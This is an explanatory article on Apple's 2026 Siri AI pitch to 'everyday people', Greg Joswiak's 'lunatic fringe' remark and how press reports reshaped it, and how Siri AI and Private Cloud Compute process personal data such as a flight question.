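# Apple's "everyday people" pitch for Siri AI and Greg Joswiak's "lunatic fringe" remark

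## What Apple said in October 2026

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the artificial intelligence features in its iPhone, iPad and Mac operating systems, such as drafting messages, cleaning up photos and answering spoken questions. Apple announced Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant Siri, in June 2026 and released it with that year's operating systems. In October 2026, two Apple executives told the press who these products are for and why they aren't troubled that other companies have more capable AI. Greg Joswiak, who runs Apple's marketing, contrasted "everyday people" with a "lunatic fringe" in Silicon Valley. John Ternus, chief executive since September, pointed to how much of a person's life is already on their phone.

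Most readers learned of both arguments through news reports. Reporters shortened the arguments, added headlines and sometimes coined their own names for them, so some of the phrases now in use came from journalists rather than Apple.

### The products and the two executives

Apple released the first version of Apple Intelligence in October 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was widely considered a misstep, with several features late, and that Apple was under pressure when it opened its annual developer conference on 8 June 2026. There Apple presented the next generation of Apple Intelligence, along with Siri AI. In that day's press release, Apple (2026) promised "powerful AI capabilities" in "everyday experiences", with the latest Apple Foundation Models built deep into its platforms. The Apple models behind Siri AI build on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The two companies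 announced the arrangement in a joint statement in early 2026, according to iMagazine's Polish report *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026).

Apple says Siri AI is set apart by its use of personal context, such as the user's messages, mail, calendar, photos and what is on the screen. *John Ternus e l'iPhone Duo sulla copertina e nell'intervista di TIME* (Notarianni, 2026) gives two examples of what Siri AI can do with the user's consent: find a flight confirmation in their email and gather the information they need before an appointment. Apple runs such requests on the device where it can and sends more complex ones to Private Cloud Compute, servers it designed to keep no user data and to be open to outside inspection. Apple's product page describes Siri AI as "grounded in your context, and private at every step" and states that it works only in select languages. Apple released it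 in the United States in September. Notarianni, writing for Italian readers, cautions that the new functions' usefulness in daily life and their arrival in other markets remain to be seen.

Joswiak is Apple's senior vice president of worldwide marketing. Ternus rose through hardware engineering and was its senior vice president when Apple announced on 20 April that he would succeed Tim Cook (Smith, 2026, *Meet John Ternus, the 51-year-old former swimming champ*, Fortune). He took over on 1 September, and Cook became executive chairman. By mid-October, Ternus had been in the job for about six weeks. According to iMagazine, he had spent most of that time on design, working in the studio several days a week with the teams responsible for hardware and interfaces.

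### The home launch

In the first half of October, Apple also launched home products built around Siri AI. The main one is HomeView, a home hub for controlling lights, locks and other connected equipment. Apple released a new Apple TV 4K and a new HomePod mini speaker too. The list of new products beside AppleInsider's *Apple's Joswiak on AI for ordinary people, not AI fans* (2026) included all three. By 15 October, when Levytam's *John Ternus Details iPhone Duo Development and Apple's AI Strategy* (2026) covered the executives' remarks for the news site iClarified, the site already had a buyer's guide to HomeView. It had also compared the new Apple TV 4K with the 2022 model and priced the upgrade at $299.

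Siri AI connects these devices to the argument about everyday people. The connection is a little weaker than it looks, because a kitchen hub serves a household, while the advantage Ternus claims for Siri AI depends on what one person keeps on one phone.

### The TIME profile

Nearly everything quoted that month comes from TIME's *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026), a profile by Andrew R. Chow published online on 15 October. The profile is part of the magazine's annual list of best inventions and is tied to the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone. Ternus is on the cover of the issue, which MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026) dates to 26 October. Apple introduced the Duo in September and opened orders on 16 October, the day after the profile appeared. Christoffel (2026) notes in *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak* that Chow spoke to Ternus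 and a few other executives, including Joswiak.

The profile and the home launch came in the same month and both involved Siri AI, but Joswiak was talking about Apple's AI in general, for an article about a phone. His argument covers any product with Siri AI, so it is fair to hold HomeView to it. However, he did not make the "lunatic fringe" remark to promote the home devices.

The passage that spread is a single paragraph, which Heer (2026) reproduced the same day in *Here's to the Normal Ones* on the blog Pixel Envy. Chow begins by reporting that Ternus and other Apple executives "aren't concerned". Amid a "populist AI backlash", Chow writes, the executives claim that Apple's AI is "modest but personalized and privacy-preserving" and of real use to ordinary people, unlike AI that merely dazzles Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe". Chow credits that phrase to Joswiak. Several AI companies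 say they aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Ternus argues at the end of the paragraph that even if they succeed, users "will still want to talk to it on Apple devices".

Chow's paragraph quotes only the words "lunatic fringe" from Joswiak. MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026) quotes "everyday people" from the same interview. Chow's paragraph uses "ordinary people" instead, without quotation marks, so "everyday people" probably comes from another part of the profile.

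iMagazine paraphrases Joswiak's longer answer. Asked about OpenAI's plans to make hardware, he said Apple did not feel threatened by them, then talked about whom Apple builds for. He said Apple does not make its products for the ardent believers in AI who are chasing superintelligence, though it likes them and they are free to use what it sells. Apple's aim, he said, is to make AI better for ordinary people. A short Hungarian summary, iTouch.hu's *Apple AI* (2026), also says that enthusiasts for superintelligence can use the products. Both articles drew on American reports of the TIME interview, so the second only weakly confirms the first, and neither is a reliable source for Joswiak's exact words because the wording has passed through another language.

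Still, the gist of Joswiak's remark seems safe to rely on, and it is milder than the phrase that circulated, "lunatic fringe." He was describing a target market. People outside it can still be customers, and he did not argue that their interest in AI is mistaken, only that Apple is not designing for it.

The adjectives in the famous paragraph are Chow's summary of what several executives said. "Personalized" and "privacy-preserving" match the sense of Apple's product page, which promises AI that is "centered around you and your needs" and private throughout. "Modest" is more doubtful, because Apple's June press release described "powerful" capabilities and a "bold new architecture", and the product page calls the new capabilities "incredible". An Apple executive may have used a humbler word in conversation with Chow, but these published materials don't support citing "modest" as Apple's official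 description of its AI.

Chow also supplies the popular backlash against AI as background to the executives' case. That is reasonable for a journalist to do, and the backlash may well be what Apple has in mind, but Chow's paragraph does not attribute the thought to anyone at the company.

Ternus's point about superintelligence is also a paraphrase, and it makes most sense as a reply to the concern that Apple could be left behind if superintelligent AI transformed industry and society. In iMagazine's account, Chow observes that Apple trains its own models but is far behind the leaders. In other words, Apple has no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Ternus neither predicts superintelligence nor dismisses it. Notarianni reports that, during a meeting at Apple's Fifth Avenue store in New York, Ternus reasoned that people will still need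 physical objects to communicate, take pictures, look at photos of those they love, and get through the day's tasks, so even a much more advanced AI would need devices to reach them. This argument covers how people would use such an AI, but not who would build it.

AppleInsider paraphrased Joswiak as saying that Apple Intelligence "isn't made to be like Claude, Grok, or other AI tools" that the "lunatic fringe" praises. The TIME paragraph and iMagazine's version of the longer answer mention neither Anthropic's Claude nor xAI's Grok, so the examples appear to be AppleInsider's own. iMagazine notes that Joswiak does not explain whom the phrase refers to. In *Apple is right about the wild west of AI*, an opinion piece for 9to5Mac, Lovejoy (2026) writes that Joswiak applied it to "the most ambitious figures in the AI race".

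AppleInsider takes the "lunatic fringe" to be enthusiasts who admire certain products, while Lovejoy takes it to be the people racing to build them. Chow describes the fringe as an audience for AI companies to dazzle, which is closer to AppleInsider's reading. Joswiak's own longer answer, about believers chasing superintelligence, could describe either group.

### "Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT"

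The other line from that week is less well supported. On 16 October, Tom's Guide published Amanda Caswell's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. The subheading adds the claim, attributed to Apple's new chief executive, Ternus, that Siri's biggest advantage "isn't intelligence". Caswell opens by writing that Ternus is making the case that Siri doesn't need to win the race for intelligence. These are all Caswell's or an editor's words, not quotations from Ternus.

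Caswell refers to "a new interview", which is most likely Chow's. The article came out one day after the TIME profile, and Ternus's other long interviews of the season appeared in late September and at the end of October. The content also fits. According to iMagazine, when Chow asked about Siri AI's reliance on Gemini, Ternus replied that Apple does not aim to make every element of a product. It makes the things in which it can offer a real difference, and tries to put all its energy into what matters most. Ternus then said that Siri AI's advantage is that the user's whole life is on the phone, so the assistant can use that information in a way nobody else can.

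In this answer, Ternus claimed an advantage for Siri AI. Caswell ranked that advantage above intelligence, which is a fair reading of an executive who had just explained why Apple is content to take the underlying model from Google. Caswell then turned the ranking into a statement about what Siri can do without. The resulting headline depends on something like the claim that a weaker assistant with access to someone's mail would serve that person better than a stronger one without it, and Ternus did not claim that in the reported answer.

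Ternus made similar remarks to other interviewers that autumn. In September he told Mouloud Achour, host of the French programme Clique, that Siri AI "is not your friend", according to MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus on the iPhone Duo* (2026). Lilian Rincon, who is responsible for Apple's AI products, made much the same point in the TIME profile, by Notarianni's account, saying that Apple designed Siri to assist people and avoided turning it into a virtual companion. This makes the contrast with the rest of the industry somewhat more specific, because it identifies a kind of product that Apple has chosen not to make.

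Wired published Steven Levy's profile of Ternus at the end of October. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) quotes the profile, in which Ternus says he does not want to ship "AI for AI's sake". Ternus told Levy that if Apple does the work properly, people will not have to think about whether AI or more traditional software produced the result, and that what counts is whether they love it. This standard is harder for an outsider to check than the one in the TIME interview, where the advantage lay in personal data.

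Blake adds that Ternus resisted two common accounts of Apple's position: that the company is hopelessly behind with Siri, and that it is cleverly sitting out the spending on frontier models. "Everyone has an opinion," he told Levy. "I really like where we're at."

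## Who counts as "everyday people" and as the "lunatic fringe"

Joswiak did not define either group. TIME and MacRumors quote two short, contrasting phrases of his, so any definition has to come from his longer answer about OpenAI's hardware plans. In that answer, the people Apple does not build for are AI devotees who want superintelligence, and everyone else is an ordinary person for whom Apple hopes to make AI better. "Everyday people" are therefore those who don't share the devotees' enthusiasm. In the reported answer, Joswiak did not specify their age, income, job or level of skill.

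Joswiak divided people into groups, but in its June press release Apple used "everyday" to describe experiences, and wrote about simplifying the things its users do every day. Types of task don't neatly match groups of people, because the same person can, in one morning, ask an assistant for a bus time and have an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) rewrite a program.

### Builders, enthusiasts and heavy users

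"Lunatic fringe" could refer to the people building towards superintelligence, to enthusiasts who follow every new model, or to anyone who uses AI heavily.

Lovejoy takes "lunatic fringe" to mean the builders, and the context supports this reading. Joswiak was answering a question about a rival company. According to iMagazine, he attributed Apple's confidence to its ability to combine hardware, software and services into a better experience than anyone else's. "Chasing superintelligence" also describes a laboratory's work better than a hobby.

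The word "fringe" is a problem for this reading. In Gizmodo's *Apple's Biggest AI Advantage*, published in September 2026, five weeks before the TIME profile, Webb Wright recalled that belief in a world-changing and possibly world-ending AI was once considered fringe even in Silicon Valley. The heads of the largest AI companies now hold that belief openly. Wright cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" as high as 25%, and Elon Musk, whose figure is 10% to 20%. If Joswiak meant these people, he was calling the leaders of the AI industry its fringe, which a marketing executive talking about competitors may well have intended.

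The builders are also less single-minded than the phrase suggests. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the AI companies to agree on a limit to AI's intelligence and to have protections in place before anyone raises that limit. People who pursue a goal regardless of the consequences do not usually propose limits on it, though Altman and Brockman evidently expect someone to reach it.

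AppleInsider prefers to read "lunatic fringe" as meaning the enthusiasts, and Chow's verb "dazzling" fits that reading. So does Joswiak's friendliness towards these people, which is how a company talks about customers it has decided not to design for. The phrase's history also supports this reading. Theodore Roosevelt popularised it in 1913, in a review of a modern art exhibition, where he remarked that any forward movement is apt to have a lunatic fringe among its followers. Someone using the phrase in Roosevelt's sense mocks only a movement's most excitable supporters, which would suit a company that sells AI itself.

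The case for reading "lunatic fringe" as heavy AI users is much weaker. In his reported answer, Joswiak doesn't mention how often or for how long anyone uses AI. Someone who sees only the headline could still easily take the phrase that way, because "everyday people" sounds like people who have little to do with AI.

The quoted phrases alone don't make clear whether the "lunatic fringe" means people who build AI or people who are enthusiastic about it. The longer answer supports including anyone in either group who sees more capable AI as a goal in itself. That definition excludes someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day without knowing which model it runs on.

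### The nurse who asks ChatGPT about her rota

A nurse might use ChatGPT every day to work out which shifts she could swap without working two nights in a row, and to draft a polite message to her manager. She has no interest in superintelligence, so she is an everyday person if the groups are defined by what people want from AI. She would belong to the fringe only if they were defined by how much people use it.

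In that case the fringe would be enormous. In February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and Google said its Gemini chatbot had more than 750 million monthly users. The two figures can't be added together because many people use both products, and a monthly count includes people who open an app only once.

The best evidence that these hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for ordinary things is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, a group of OpenAI researchers and academic economists. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. No one on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by its topic, by what the user wanted, and by whether it seemed to concern paid work. The researchers checked this sorting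 against human judgements on a separate, public collection of chatbot conversations.

Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of the use. Practical guidance includes how-to advice and tutoring, and tutoring or teaching made up about a tenth of all messages. Much of the writing involved edits, summaries, translations and other changes to text the user had supplied. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

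ChatGPT's users had changed too. In its first months, about four in five users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By mid-2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine names. Adoption was growing fastest in poorer countries. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, when it had 700 million weekly users.

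OpenAI employees wrote much of the paper, and the company has an interest in showing that its product appeals to a broad public. The sample covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out company accounts and the coding tools that connect to a model directly, where professional programmers do much of their work. The 4.2% therefore understates programming as a share of everything people do with AI, and coding agents have spread widely since the sample ended. The sample also skews young, with people under 26 sending nearly half of the messages from adults. Even so, the nurse's use of ChatGPT is close to typical of what the researchers found.

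*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, matched more than four million conversations with Claude to a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. About 37% belonged to computing and mathematical work. If the "lunatic fringe" is technical, this gives some support to AppleInsider's choice of Claude as an example of what the fringe admires. But the figure doesn't separate enthusiasts from programmers who use Claude simply because it fixes bugs.

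Apple's pitch is awkward because its competitor OpenAI reached people like the nurse first. OpenAI pursues superintelligence, but it also runs ChatGPT, which may be the most widely used AI product among the everyday people Joswiak has in mind. They use it mostly for advice, facts and help with writing, so it does not fit Chow's description of AI that merely dazzles insiders.

### The parent who has never opened a chatbot

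A parent who has never tried a chatbot is an everyday person under any reading of the phrase, and Joswiak's description fits such people best. In early 2025, a Pew Research Center survey found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. The share was 58% among those under 30 but 10% among those aged 65 and over, and it was 18% among people with no education beyond high school. These shares have almost certainly risen since. An assistant that comes with a phone they already own could reach people who have never used a chatbot, because they wouldn't have to choose a product or open an account.

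Some of them may be staying away on purpose. Chow placed Apple's pitch amid a "populist AI backlash", and surveys have found at least widespread unease. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the reverse.

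Pew has also compared the public with specialists, which is closer to Joswiak's division than any count of users. In two 2024 surveys, it put the same questions to American adults and to about 1,000 people who had presented work at AI conferences. Among the specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The specialists were also far more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally. Specialists who are optimistic about AI aren't necessarily pursuing superintelligence, and many conference speakers work on modest problems. Still, attitudes inside and outside the field differ widely, so Joswiak's contrast describes how people feel about AI much better than it describes who uses it.

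The backlash combines several complaints, and Apple's pitch addresses some better than others. In the paragraph as Heer reproduces it, the words "populist AI backlash" link to a TIME cover story about the popular movement around AI data centres. Wright, in Gizmodo, describes a more dramatic fear of AI that its makers could not control, raised by a series of autonomous hacks earlier in 2026. In the week of Apple's September launch event, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the technology had a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. The singer Sheryl Crow pleaded on Instagram for leaders to act, and lawmakers from both American parties called on Congress to rein in the race to superintelligence.

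In that context, Wright argues that Apple's advantage is making AI seem mundane. At the September event, AI was a background theme, a tool for touching up photos or getting walking directions, and Wright thinks millions of frightened people could accept a pitch like that. Wright only guesses at what Ternus was thinking, but the article shows that an outside observer had noticed Apple's tone and thought it was good business before Joswiak made his "lunatic fringe" remark.

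A calm tone may reassure someone who fears superintelligence, but it offers less reassurance to someone who objects to data centres, because Siri AI also sends more complex requests to servers.

Lovejoy, writing four days after the profile, warns that predicting the future of AI is risky but says Apple is "absolutely right about the dangers". He agrees about the hazards of the race, and this doesn't depend on Joswiak's account of Apple's customers, so a reader could share all of Lovejoy's worries and still find ChatGPT more useful than Siri.

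Many people seem to be both worried about AI and willing to use it. In the same June 2025 Pew survey in which half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, 73% said they would let it assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Apple is offering roughly that kind of help, and the 73% figure is the strongest evidence that a pitch built on small, familiar uses has an audience. It is harder to say whether that audience will prefer Apple's version, since any company can describe its AI as a household helper.

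Courting people who are tired of technology is also risky for Apple, because the parent who has avoided chatbots may have doubts about the iPhone too. Heer points out that TIME's list of best inventions, the occasion for the profile, includes the Brick and the Dumbphone 2, both meant to get people to put their smartphones away.

### The programmer who runs models on a Mac Studio

The Mac Studio is a compact desktop computer that Apple sells mainly to professionals. Some programmers buy it to run AI models at home because of its memory. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a computer can only run it at a reasonable speed if the weights fit in memory that its graphics processor can reach quickly. On most PCs, the graphics card has its own, fairly small memory. Apple's chips let the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool, so a single Mac can hold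 a model that would otherwise need several expensive cards. The owner can download a model whose developer has published the weights and use it without sending any work to another company's servers.

Apple has encouraged people to run large AI models on their own Macs. When it announced a new Mac Studio in March 2025, with up to 512 gigabytes of shared memory, it advertised that the machine could run language models with more than 600 billion parameters entirely in memory. Hardly anyone needs that capacity for everyday tasks such as editing an email. On Apple's earnings call at the end of April 2026, Tim Cook, then chief executive, said demand for the Mac mini and Mac Studio had been higher than expected because customers were adopting them for AI and agents faster than Apple had predicted. He expected supplies to stay tight for several months.

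Heer jokes in his post that he hopes Joswiak's remark will upset the "lunatic fringe" so much that refurbished Mac Studios come back into stock. The joke is ironic because the people Joswiak was dismissing had been buying Apple's computers faster than Apple could make them.

The programmer is a heavy user and quite possibly an enthusiast who tries each new model as it appears, but owning a Mac Studio does not make someone a builder of superintelligence. Joswiak's longer answer allows for such a person, since he said devotees may use Apple's products. But "may use" understates Apple's connection to a group it has advertised to and discussed with its investors.

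The remark makes more sense if it applies only to Apple Intelligence, as MacRumors' summary has it, and not to everything Apple sells, as iMagazine's paraphrase would imply. Apple can design its assistant for nurses and parents while designing a desktop for programmers. The division is then between product lines, and one customer can belong to both groups. A programmer might well use Siri AI to find a flight confirmation on a phone while a much larger model works through a lot of code on a desktop. The two groups also want some of the same things. A common reason to run a model at home is to keep one's files off other people's servers, which is close to the privacy Apple promises everyone else.

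### "The rest of us" and "the crazy ones"

Apple has distinguished insiders from ordinary people before. In 1984, it advertised the first Macintosh as "the computer for the rest of us". "The rest of us" meant the majority who could not use a computer because they had not learned to type commands. Apple offered them pictures on a screen and a mouse to point with. It used "for the rest of us" again 40 years later at the launch of Apple Intelligence, which Goldman (2024) covered for Fortune in *Apple's big AI announcements were all about AI 'for the rest of us'*.

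Joswiak's "everyday people" are recognisably the customers Apple called "the rest of us" in 1984, but the barrier they faced then has gone. A chatbot takes plain language, and hundreds of millions of people learned to use one without Apple's help. If there is a comparable barrier in 2026, it may be in Apple's own products. Snell (2026), in *The road to the next insanely great Mac is paved with AI*, recalls that Steve Jobs wanted computers to be as easy to use as household appliances. Snell argues that Apple's devices have since become so complicated that average users struggle to find or use many of their features, and that intelligent agents could help. On this view, Siri AI would be for "the rest of us" in much the same sense as in 1984, because people could ask for features they would not have found in a menu. That is a better argument for the everyday pitch than the contrast with Silicon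 Valley.

The other slogan, "Here's to the crazy ones", fits less comfortably. It opened the television advertisement for Apple's 1997 "Think Different" campaign, which celebrated misfits, rebels and troublemakers over footage of people such as Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. The advertisement ended with the line that people crazy enough to think they can change the world are the ones who do. Someone trying to build superintelligence could reasonably think that description applies to them. Heer reversed the slogan in the title of his post, "Here's to the Normal Ones".

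Apple's position explains much of the change. In 1997 it was close to bankruptcy and had few customers, and praising outsiders was a way to make those customers feel special for being in a minority. In 2026 it sells phones to people of every kind, and it has more to gain by telling them that they are normal. Joswiak joined Apple in 1986 and has worked there through both periods.

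## How Siri AI uses personal data

Apple offers nurses, parents and programmers the same assistant, which draws on their "personal context", meaning the messages, mail and other material already on their devices. Tracing where that material goes during a single request helps show whether "personalized" and "privacy-preserving" are fair descriptions.

### One question about a flight

Suppose someone asks their iPhone, "When does my mother's flight land, and can I still make dinner?" Apple demonstrated a very similar request in its June 2024 keynote. No single app has the answer. The flight number is in a text or email, the actual landing time is on the web, dinner is in the calendar, and the drive time from the airport comes from a maps app.

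According to Apple (2026), Siri AI handles requests like this by using a "system orchestrator" to reach the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox. Spotlight is the search system on Apple's devices, and its index is a searchable record of what a device holds. The App Toolbox appears to be the collection of actions that apps make available to Siri. Apple says both work entirely on the device. It did not give the exact order in which these parts run, but the most likely order is fairly easy to infer.

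The user starts with "Hey Siri", the side button or a swipe down from the top of the screen. Software turns the speech into text, and a language model identifies two questions in it. The second is ambiguous, since "make dinner" can mean cooking it or getting to it. A restaurant booking in the calendar would indicate that the user means getting to it. If the calendar were empty that evening, Siri AI would have to guess or ask.

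Siri AI then has to identify "my mother" in the user's contacts and find the text or forwarded booking that contains her flight number. Apple gives similar examples, such as finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. The search can find the wrong item. If the mother sent her itinerary in March and a message changing her flight in May, a search that returns only the March message will lead to a confident answer about the wrong flight. A more capable model would not help unless it also received the May message.

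The mother's message can give only the scheduled time. To find out that the plane is 40 minutes late, Siri AI has to use the web, which Apple says it can do for up-to-date answers. A server therefore receives a query about the flight, but the query needs to include only the flight number, not the message. Apple did not say in the announcement who supplies the web results or what the supplier learns from the query.

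The phone also has to use a model that can do the reasoning. An on-device model can probably pick a flight number out of a text, but working out whether a delayed landing leaves time for the drive to a reservation is harder. The phone sends work beyond its on-device models to Private Cloud Compute. Users don't choose where a request runs, and Apple says only that it depends on complexity. Since 2024, the iPhone's privacy settings have offered a report of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute.

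Apple's phrase "entirely on device" describes only the index and the search. The passage that the search finds may still leave the phone, because a server model can't process the mother's message unless the phone sends it the relevant part.

Siri AI may then act through an app. It could get a travel time from a maps app or, if the user seems unlikely to make it to dinner on time, draft a text telling the others to start. Apple says that when Siri writes in Mail and Messages, it can match the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with that recipient, so the draft would also draw on personal context.

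After Siri AI answers, the Siri app saves the conversation, including the mother's flight, and syncs it across the user's devices through iCloud. Apple's promise not to store data applies to the Private Cloud Compute servers that process a request, not to this saved history.

Some features, such as Call Context, which Apple announced the same day, run only on the device. When the user calls an airline, Call Context shows a confirmation code from Mail in the Phone app. It finds the code based on whom the user is calling, not what they say. A small model can handle this narrow task, and probably many of the other things people want from a phone.

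### The models on the phone and on the servers

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's previous generation of models, which had one model for devices and one for servers. In June 2026, Apple introduced five models that it built with Google. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model, and a model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Model | Size | Where it runs | Main work |
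|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | General text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On more powerful devices | Includes expressive voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not given at launch | Apple's own chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not given at launch | Apple's own chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing images |
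| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not given at launch | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, under Private Cloud Compute | Complex reasoning and agent tasks |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusual because it is too large to fit in a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, alongside the user's photos and apps, and loads only part of it at a time. Many large models divide much of their network into groups of parameters called experts and select different ones for each token (a word or piece of a word), so they use only a fraction of their parameters at once. Flash storage is too slow to swap experts that often, so Apple's model selects a set after reading the prompt and changes it only occasionally. It keeps that set in memory along with some shared experts that always stay loaded.

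The method comes from Apple's research. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025), Hou, Chen and colleagues trained a model to select the parameters that suited each prompt. With 3 billion active parameters, it beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by 5 to 8 percentage points in areas such as mathematics and coding, and roughly matched a model three times the size. A phone can therefore do more than its memory would suggest, although it might still be unable to answer the flight question.

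Apple's published tests compare the new models mainly with its old ones. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. The gap was much wider for the server model, AFM 3 Cloud, which they preferred on 64.7% of prompts, compared with 8.7% for the 2025 model. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud Pro's text answers was about 10% higher than with AFM 3 Cloud's. Graders also preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7% to 17.6%, and scored the new voices 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87. These gains are sizeable, but Apple's own graders measured them, and none of the tests measures how often Siri AI finds the right message.

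According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple distilled its models from unspecified versions of Google's Gemini models, which means it trained them on the larger models' outputs. This does not mean that Siri AI passes questions to the Gemini chatbot. Apple says the finished models run only on its devices and in Private Cloud Compute, and that it does not train them on users' private data or their interactions with Siri.

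### The design of Private Cloud Compute

Most cloud services encrypt data on its way to a server, but the server then decrypts it, and the company running the server can read it, log it or hand it over. Users depend on the company's policy to keep their data private. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to protect data with technical barriers instead of policy wherever it could.

As Apple's security engineers explained at the time, the phone checks the servers before it sends them anything. Each server supplies a public key and a signed measurement of the software it runs. The phone compares the measurement with a public log of approved releases. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass this check, so the machines that route the request can't read it. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and one-time credentials prove that the request comes from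 a legitimate user without revealing which one.

The server uses the request to produce an answer and then deletes the request. Apple left out the remote log-in tools that administrators normally use. The server also discards its storage key whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a post by its security and software teams, lists five requirements behind this design. "Stateless computation" means a server keeps nothing after it answers. "Enforceable guarantees" have to rest on the technology itself, and "no privileged runtime access" means staff have no special way in. "Non-targetability" means an attacker shouldn't be able to target one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" means outsiders can confirm that the servers run the software Apple published.

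Until 2026, Apple met these requirements with its own chips in its own data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, on servers with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with a feature called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. The servers use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates and encrypts a running program so that the owner of the machine can't look inside, but Apple says it does not depend on that alone. It keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system, and for parts that could leak user data it requires proof of integrity from at least two independent vendors. The encryption keys are stored in a separate virtual machine. Apple also controls the software, and its devices won't communicate with any server running a version that Apple has not approved.

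Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, state that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. NVIDIA makes a similar case for its Blackwell chips. Both companies are suppliers, so their statements are better evidence of who is involved than of whether the protections work.

The Google servers were also unfinished when Apple announced them. Apple described the summer of 2026 as a preview period, during which the servers would move gradually towards the full set of protections. InfoQ (2026) noted that Apple's own servers would continue in parallel and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. The most demanding requests go to the Google servers, the newest part of the system. These requests could easily include questions like the one about the flight, which needs several tools and several pieces of personal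 data.

### What outsiders have found, and what remains a matter of trust

Apple publishes the server software so researchers can inspect it, and Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026) mentions rewards of up to $1 million for serious vulnerabilities. For the Google servers, Apple promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live machines in a research mode, and release an updated security guide later in the year.

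Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, praised the design in June 2024, writing that an excellent team with a huge budget would probably build something much like it. He was less happy that a phone could send data to the servers without notifying its owner.

In August 2025, Yoav Magid of Lumia Security reported that when people dictated WhatsApp messages to the old Siri, it sent the text and the recipient's details to Apple's ordinary servers rather than Private Cloud Compute. Apple replied that this came from the way other apps worked with Siri and was not a problem with Apple Intelligence. Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so the finding may be out of date, but the distinction in Apple's reply still matters to users because the guarantees of Private Cloud Compute cover only the data that passes through it.

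Other researchers have attacked the kind of hardware Apple now uses at Google. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. The team extracted the secret keys used to prove that an Intel TDX system is genuine, and used them to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing as well. An attacker would need to get inside the data centre and open the server. Apple's hardware ledger and its requirement for two independent proofs should make such an attack harder to carry out unnoticed, but it is difficult to judge whether they are enough without the details Apple promised for the security guide.

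Even users who find the design convincing have to trust Apple on some points. The phone checks the servers, but Apple also writes the phone's software and could in principle change both, though it would risk a researcher noticing. Users must also trust that enough capable people are examining the published code, that guards and locks protect the buildings, and that the phone sends no more of their mail than a task requires. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, developers can use Apple's on-device model in their apps or connect to cloud models such as Claude and Gemini. Apple's promise about its own servers doesn't cover apps that connect to those cloud models.

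"Privacy-preserving" is still a reasonable description. Apple has gone to great trouble to make itself unable to read what its servers process, which a privacy policy alone would not do. The term describes how Apple handles a request better than it describes everything a person does with an iPhone.

### Memory and connected accounts

Siri AI's personal context comes from data already on the user's phone, while a chatbot's memory builds up from what the user tells it. ChatGPT's memory might include that a user is vegetarian, for example, because the user mentioned it in an earlier conversation. Someone who has never spoken to an assistant may have ten years of email on their phone, and Siri AI can search it on the first day. This makes personal context especially suitable for a parent who has never opened a chatbot.

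In June, Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, distinguished Siri from a separate chatbot, describing it as a conversational tool for use in the moment (Spoonauer, 2026, *Craig Federighi on Siri AI*). The new Siri app makes the difference somewhat less clear because it stores old conversations.

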